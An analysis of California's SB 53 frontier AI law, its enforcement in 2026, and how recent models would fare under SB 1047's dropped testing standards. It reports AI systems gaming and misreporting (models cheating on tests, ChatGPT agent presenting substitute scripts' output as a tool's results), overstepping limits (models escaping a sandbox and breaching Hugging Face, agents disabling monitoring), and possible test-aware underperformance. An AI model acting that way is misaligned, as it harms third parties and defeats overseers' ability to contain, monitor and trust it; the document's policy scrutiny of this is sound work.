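In finding (p), one of the statements of purpose at the start of the law, the Legislature declared its intent to create more transparency but added that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This suggests that lawmakers did not think publishing a framework could replace being careful. The finding imposes no duty, so the Attorney General can't fine a company for ignoring it, but courts can use it to interpret unclear provisions.

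Under a later clause, which has more legal effect, the duties in SB 53 are "cumulative" with those in other laws and do not relieve anyone of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported Wiener's description of the bill as a move away from liability and toward transparency, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* drew the same contrast with SB 1047. This is accurate in that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but existing liability remains, so a company that followed its framework perfectly could still lose a negligence lawsuit.

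To win a negligence suit, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to act with reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. If Osprey never promised a biology test and attackers later used its model to make a pathogen, Osprey would still have complied with SB 53, but the victims could argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Their best evidence might be the frameworks that SB 53 requires Osprey's competitors to publish.

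If Osprey had promised the test and skipped it, the victims could also point to its broken promise. California courts can presume that someone was careless if they broke a law and this caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that presumption to SB 53, because a defendant could cite finding (p) to argue that the law's purpose was transparency.

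The victims would still face the problem that a stranger committed the crime. Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if it was foreseeable, and a framework that describes how a model might help someone make a biological weapon is good evidence that the company foresaw it. This gives Osprey another reason to keep its framework general.

Negligence law would also help only after an injury. The enrolled SB 1047 gave the Attorney General a basis for asking a court to order a biology test beforehand. SB 53 does so only if Osprey has already promised to run one.

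## 2026: published frameworks in practice

When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, California gained the power to enforce testing commitments that AI companies had written for themselves. Most large developers already had a suitable document. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which it had rewritten in April 2025. Anthropic published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

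### Three frameworks compared

The table compares three documents that were in force when the law took effect. Anthropic's column describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood before the company rewrote it in February.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated evaluations and slower "deep dives", none named | "Early warning evaluations", none named | Rules for how to test, but no named tests |
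| Thresholds | Descriptions of abilities, with a number only for the speed of AI progress | Descriptions of abilities | Descriptions of abilities, with a number only for the speed of AI progress |
| Timing | Before releasing a new frontier model | Often enough to get a warning before a model reaches a threshold | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of other improvements |
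| Outside evaluators | If OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available | Optional | Advice from outside experts, and a review of procedures about once a year |

None of the three companies published the test scores it would treat as a warning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set such scores before testing, but neither framework gives the numbers. The names of the tests and the results appear later, in the report on each model. SB 53 allows this, though the early versions of SB 1047 would not have.

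The timing rules are easier to check, but following them shows little about how much testing a company did. None of the three companies committed to a minimum testing period, so two days of testing before a release would satisfy OpenAI's rule as well as two months would.

Anthropic made the strongest promise about elicitation, but made it in the document it classed as voluntary. Its testers had to assume that attackers could get past a model's refusals, so a model could not pass a test by refusing to answer.

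Google DeepMind says only that it may use outside evaluators, so it can hardly break that promise. Even when a company arranges outside testing, the process has another weakness. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's 2026 laws on AI auditors, pointed out, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 53 requires a company to report how far outsiders took part, but not what it paid them.

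Elon Musk's xAI set numerical limits on public benchmarks in its August 2025 framework. It said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Numerical limits make a commitment clearer and let outsiders check it, but the company still chooses how strict they are. The biology and chemistry limit also measures how often a model refuses, not what it is able to do. If a model answers 5% of forbidden questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. An attacker can also keep rephrasing the question.

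*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against criteria based on risk management in other industries. The companies received between 8% and 35% of the available marks. The scores measure how thorough the frameworks were, not whether companies followed them. Outsiders would find compliance much harder to score, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish or even keep their test records.

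### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) classed the model as High in biology, like other recent OpenAI models, but not in AI self-improvement. It also treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for any OpenAI release. A model at that level could help cause significant harm through hacking, especially if automated or used at scale.

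Nolan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI appeared to have released such a model without these safeguards.

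OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card. The company's tests had not shown long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

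The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and was now Encode's general counsel, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

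#### Did OpenAI comply with its framework?

Under SB 53, OpenAI must "comply with" its framework, and the law's good-faith exception covers only false statements. An honest misreading would therefore not excuse OpenAI if the framework required the safeguards. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading of the framework was right.

No court has decided how to interpret a frontier AI framework. It resembles a contract because the company drafts it, and judges often interpret ambiguous contracts against the drafter, which would hurt OpenAI. It also resembles a penalty law because the state can fine the company for breaking it, and judges tend to interpret ambiguous penalty laws in favor of whoever faces the penalty, which would help OpenAI. OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous makes the case less one-sided than the Midas Project suggested,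 but it also shows that the company knew about the ambiguity when it released the model.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework on the day of the release and publishing the new version, with a justification, by March 7. But it said it was explaining what the framework had always meant, so by its account it had no change to justify. If companies can settle disputed wording this way, they can avoid the duty to justify a change by calling it a clarification. A note in a system card is also harder to find than a new version of the framework.

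OpenAI would probably not be liable under the ban on misleading statements. Its spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process", which would be wrong if the framework required more. But OpenAI had published its reading of the framework and its reasons, so it would have a good argument that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

#### A safeguard that depends on an uncertain test

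OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests while it worked on better ones. Under its reading, a model that does badly on the proxy tests doesn't need the safeguards, so the company can skip them because of a negative result, which is usually weaker evidence than a positive one.

A more cautious company would have applied the safeguards unless it could show that the model lacked autonomy. SB 53 doesn't say whether a company should apply safeguards when its tests are inconclusive. Under the enrolled SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a careful developer would have released the model on this evidence, however the framework was interpreted.

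Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He had a point, since OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking. But the Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific risk level, which may lead other companies to keep their frameworks vague.

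Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars. The limit is $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to show more than one violation to reach that amount. A representative of the Attorney General's office told her the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine or lawsuit over the release has been made public.

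### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24 and was a much larger change than the one OpenAI denied making. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also added published plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

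Rewriting the voluntary policy did not by itself trigger SB 53's duty to publish changes, because Anthropic had named the Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under the law. If the voluntary policy had been that framework, the rewrite would clearly have been a material modification, and Anthropic would have had until March 26 to publish the new text and a justification.

Anthropic explained itself anyway, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on, and that testing was often too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. This explanation would easily have met SB 53's requirement for a justification. SB 1047 had also run into the problem of imprecise testing.

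Critics could reasonably see the first reason as proof that voluntary promises fail when they become expensive. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly to discourage companies from weakening their commitments, but the law lets them weaken even the frameworks it makes binding.

A company that keeps two documents can promise more in its voluntary policy than it would risk putting in its legal one. With a single document, SB 53 might push it to delete its most ambitious commitments. But readers may think the state can enforce a voluntary pledge when it can't. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because it covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore could not have kept the pledge on its website while secretly planning to ignore it, though it was free to withdraw the pledge.

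### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta started preparing before the law took effect. In late 2025 his office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's client note *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In February 2026 he told Reuters about a program to build the office's expertise in AI oversight, according to Mediafax's Romanian report on the interview, *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His examples were chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or gave them instructions about suicide, and SB 53 covers neither.

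Attorney General Bonta's office turned to frontier models after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

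On November 16, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers things that harm a community or a considerable number of people. The first page does not cite SB 53.

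Two of the state's allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring. But an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk. The older laws don't have those limits. The unfair competition law also has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53, so the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, not that they were unreasonable.

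The two laws also differ in their penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. It would take 400 violations of the older law to reach $1 million, but courts can count those violations broadly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, based partly on a count of individual misleading communications.

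Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he is challenging and wants a judge to order the company to change them. SB 53 mentions neither remedy, but a breach of it could help the state show that a business practice was unlawful.

OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company said it had been working constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

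#### Incidents the law may not reach

The state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The Attorney General learned the number through an investigation. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these cases, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or injury.

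Other cases might qualify under the rule on deception. In October, according to the state, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. But the company first decides whether such behavior raises catastrophic risk enough to report under SB 53, and the state may have no way of knowing that the company faced this decision.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, so the lack of one in 2026 doesn't show that companies reported nothing or that officials ignored what they received. The office's files may contain some of the law's most useful evidence, but lawmakers considering changes in 2026 had no public summary of it.

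Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on outsiders and egregious cases, and the record so far supports this. The Midas Project noticed the GPT-5.3-Codex issue by reading public documents. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

#### A lawsuit by advocacy groups

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation but gives private parties no right to sue when a company breaks its framework. Four advocacy groups therefore sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the unfair competition law in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's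 *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders, not money.

The groups claim the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. All five had published frameworks that were supposed to be that plan, so the groups are in effect asking a judge to decide whether the frameworks are good enough, a question SB 53 doesn't cover.

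The groups will first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending resources to respond to the practice, so the groups may qualify this way.

### Federal pressure on the law

In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told federal agencies to consider national rules that might override state laws.

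The order does not suspend SB 53. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can displace a state law. Congress had already dropped one proposal to block state AI rules, and Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed another in the annual defense bill.

The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, which Bonta opposed, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The commission regulates communications networks, and its authority over AI developers is doubtful. In a similar dispute in 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not stop California from imposing net neutrality rules on internet providers after giving up its own authority to impose them.

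A Justice Department lawsuit would be a more direct threat. The department could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce or compels companies to speak, though the law's focus on factual disclosure helps California against the second argument. The threat may also have influenced what the state was willing to add to the law, but nothing published shows that it stopped Bonta from enforcing SB 53.

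In autumn 2026, SB 53 was still in force and had gained unexpected support. In August, OpenAI called it an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The bill OpenAI had opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, not SB 53, though Engadget described the company's position as a reversal. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for fast-changing technology.

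The federal alternative was voluntary. In September, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 lets officials fine a company that breaks its framework, but the accord gives no official that power.

### The Carnegie report on implementation

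The most detailed advice on making SB 53 work came on November 10 in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and others. They identify choices that California must make early and may have to live with for years:

- which companies the rules should cover
- how detailed frameworks should be
- how officials should sort information about incidents and decide what needs attention

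The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on the second choice. If the framework had specified when the safeguards applied, the Midas Project and OpenAI would have had little to argue about. The 80 losses of control are relevant to the third choice, because officials can't sort reports that companies don't have to send.

SB 53 doesn't give any agency the power to write binding rules on how detailed a framework must be or to change which companies the law covers. On both questions, California will have to rely on persuasion, lawsuits or new legislation. The Office of Emergency Services has more control over how it handles incident reports.

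The report calls for better evaluation of models and fuller incident reporting, and says the state must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. It predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, but still defends the law's basic approach of "trust but verify".

Verification was the weaker half of that approach in 2026. The approach was described as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but SB 53 has no audits or inspections. Bonta had to use a subpoena, and he says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. The state has spent months trying to learn things that an inspector or auditor with access to the company's records could have checked.

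Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Carnegie disclosed the moves and said both had finished their work on the report before they moved. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it shows how few people have the expertise California needs to carry it out.

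### Calls for rules that companies don't write

OpenAI's August proposal would address the kind of incident for which Bonta later sued the company. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and it also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Most of SB 53's public reporting begins at release, so both changes would extend the law to an earlier stage. Neither would set a standard that a model must meet before release.

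Newsom went further on November 18, when he published recommendations from a group he had convened in September. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of recursive self-improvement. These changes would bring back a general duty to test, two years after Newsom vetoed one, and the state would set the baseline instead of the companies. They would need new legislation.

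## Would recent models have passed the dropped standards?

If California brings back a general duty to test, it will have to choose a standard again. This section uses the companies' own test reports to judge how recent models would have fared under the three standards in successive versions of SB 1047 in 2024: excluding a hazardous capability, reasonable assurance and reasonable care. No court or regulator applied any of them, so the judgments below are one interpretation of the texts. They also assume that each model crossed SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost, though companies rarely publish those figures for their models.

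### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the models' system card, Anthropic said that most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks the capability. Tests that show a model has the capability are harder to run because they usually need trials with people.

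Anthropic ran one such trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
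| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4 narrowly stayed within the limit of 2.8 in the planning trial. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5%, a difference well within the 13-point spread that Anthropic reported around both averages. No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times the control group's 25%.

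Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

Opus 4 would have failed the first standard. The April 2024 text required a developer to rule out, with a margin for safety, that a model "may come close" to a hazardous capability, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was too close to such a capability to rule it out.

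Sonnet 4 is a harder case. Anthropic judged it to be below the thresholds of concern, and its score of 1.70 in the planning trial leaves some margin. But it scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation, and it beat the experts on the image questions. An executive might well have declined to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company could rule out the hazard.

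The 2024 definition also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not test for chemical risks itself but drew on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results. Relying on these bodies was reasonable, but any determination about those weapons would have rested on evidence the company could not fully see.

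Failing the first standard would not have barred Opus 4 from release, because the California Legislature's April text let a developer release a model that failed if it had reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. Anthropic did much of what the text required for such a release. In its announcement of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic described classifiers that screen prompts and answers for weapons content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

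Those safeguards would also have counted toward reasonable assurance, the standard in June and July 2024. Anthropic admitted in its report on the measures that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Reasonable assurance never meant certainty, but a court would have wanted to know how often the classifiers failed.

Reasonable care looks like the easiest of the three standards to meet. Anthropic used a control group, removed the model's safeguards, hired outside graders and let biosecurity specialists question the model for three days. It kept some thresholds and results secret but shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. The enrolled SB 1047 would have allowed this secrecy, because it required developers to keep detailed test records but not to publish them.

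### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code to complete long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and called the rating a precaution.

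Its test results were mixed:

- On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, the model beat the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).
- On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert's 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
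- Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse thought it could significantly help users, especially those with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. Under the April 2024 text, OpenAI would have had trouble claiming an exemption for o3 as well, even though it had released o3 without the High rating, because a model on the cusp of a hazardous capability comes close to having it.

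ChatGPT agent also shows a weakness in how the April text treated modified models. OpenAI described the agent as part of the same family as o3. If it was a modified copy of an earlier model with new tools, it would have counted as a derivative and needed no new test after training. The developer was supposed to have allowed for later tools when it tested the original. But SecureBio attributed the agent's new abilities mainly to finding and combining many sources, an ability that testers of the original could easily have underestimated.

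The evidence about safeguards was easier to put into numbers. On prompts from specialists who were trying to get dangerous answers, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time because of its training alone. A first monitor caught 96% of biology-related content, and a second caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set. If the three layers failed independently, the share of such requests that got through would be:

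0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

A trick that fools the model might also fool a monitor, so the two may not fail independently. But OpenAI chose prompts much harder than ordinary traffic, and it bans users who keep trying. It estimated that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent probing. A court could weigh evidence like this when deciding whether the company had reasonable assurance, and the capability tests provided nothing comparable.

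OpenAI would very likely have met the reasonable care standard, because it used outside testers and a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, and it added safeguards even though the results were inconclusive.

### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The company based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

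By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release, and that the company would limit the release.

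The August statement alone would have ruled out a positive safety determination. The firmer finding in September would not have changed the developer's duties under that standard, which were the same whether it suspected a hazardous capability or had confirmed one. SB 1047 used a different measure of cyber harm, $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, but a model that can break into many well-protected systems unaided surely "may come close" to causing that.

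Reasonable assurance would have been harder to show for Astra than for the two earlier models. Its safeguards have to stop skilled attackers and contain a model that can look for flaws in the containment. A limited release helps with the first problem because the company can check who gets access. A court might have accepted the evidence for release to a small group of vetted users and rejected it for release to the general public.

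The enrolled SB 1047 would also have applied before release. OpenAI could have tested Astra freely, but its engineers could not have used the model for everyday programming until the company had assessed it and put safeguards in place. The pause in August had a similar effect, though OpenAI imposed it under its own framework.

| Model | Company's finding | Exclude the hazard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
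|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below thresholds of concern | Doubtful | Probably | Very likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out ASL-3 | No | Arguable, with safeguards | Likely |
| ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence, treated as High | No | Arguable, with safeguards | Very likely |
| Astra | Cannot rule out Critical, then meets it | No | Hard to show beyond a limited release | Depends on the safeguards |

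The strongest models would therefore not have qualified for the exemption. Their developers would have had to rely on the safeguards route, as with Opus 4, and most of the bill's practical effect would have come from that route.

### How far the tests can be trusted

These verdicts take the companies' results at face value, but a test score can be wrong in either direction.

Some tests have become too easy. Anthropic considered its virology image questions saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored above the human average of 40% on the 350 virology questions from SecureBio that OpenAI used. Such tests can no longer show that one model is more dangerous than another, or that any of them is safe. Companies can write harder tests, but readers can't compare the new scores with those in earlier system cards. When OpenAI replaced its hacking challenges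 in 2025, models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set.

Even when a company tries hard to elicit a model's full abilities, it can't be sure it has succeeded. OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what the model could do. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed, and the model began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Anthropic found that the finished versions of its models outperformed the refusal-free versions on one virology task, though testers usually expect refusal-free versions to show the most a model can do.

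Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI lowered o3's earlier result on the laboratory procedures after removing more of this contamination.

The models' behavior also makes test results harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. SecureBio saw ChatGPT agent fail to run a biological design tool, write substitute scripts and present their output as the tool's results. In a 2025 experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Cheating mostly inflates scores, which makes a developer too cautious. A model that recognizes a test and holds back is a bigger problem for any standard that relies on negative results.

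Even an accurate score may not predict what people could do in the real world. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that written plans are much weaker evidence than practical work. After the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI asked whether the companies' biological tests measure the risk of amateurs developing weapons at all.

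The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

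This result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, and a developer could have cited it as evidence for reasonable assurance. It would not have supported a positive safety determination, because the range still includes a large effect. The result also doesn't show that the stronger models of 2026 are safe. It does suggest that trials of planning on paper may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, although the two trials used different tasks and can't be compared directly.

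### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, a test of a dangerous capability itself caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

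KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had disclosed another containment failure the day before, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then went further than asked.

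#### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have allowed the hacking test. Its enrolled text exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the duties a developer had to meet before using a model and from the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The exemption made sense because a developer can't assess a model's hacking ability without letting it hack.

But the exemption covered only reasonable evaluations. A court could have decided that testing a powerful hacking model in an environment it could escape was not reasonable, in which case OpenAI would have used the model before completing the required steps. Developers also had a separate duty, with no exception for testing, to take reasonable care in implementing other measures to keep a model from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The Attorney General could have argued that adequate containment was such a measure.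 OpenAI might have replied that the damage was far below $500 million and that nobody could have foreseen the escape, though the second argument would have been harder to make after the Mythos episode.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it. The enrolled text covered both a model acting on its own in a way that no user requested and a critical failure of technical controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. The incident did have to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing risk. That argument seems weak for the period when the models were loose with their filters off. The duty to report was clearer under the April text, which counted a critical failure of controls without proof of added risk, unless the model had an exemption.

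The enrolled text would also have allowed a fine if the Attorney General had proved a violation, because a breach of another company's systems could count as harm to property or theft.

#### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers, could have applied. OpenAI's models had bypassed its restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this.

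KQED reported that the rule's exception for evaluations covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The wording supports their reading, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The Mythos challenge would be easier to exclude under the exception because the researcher had asked for an escape. Arnold and Llerena thought a material increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest thing to show, because the damage was limited and nobody was injured.

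The Legislature chose this result in the September 2025 amendments, which, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to decide whether an incident involved deception or greater risk before the state can ask, although officials often need a report to find out. They propose reporting based on how much an event would teach the government about the risks, with periodic or combined reports to keep costs down.

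SB 53 applies to the intrusion more directly through OpenAI's own framework, which must cover risks from internal use. If OpenAI promised a level of containment during tests and failed to provide it, the Attorney General could seek a fine. The duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state may not apply, because the California Legislature didn't specify whether an evaluation counts as use.

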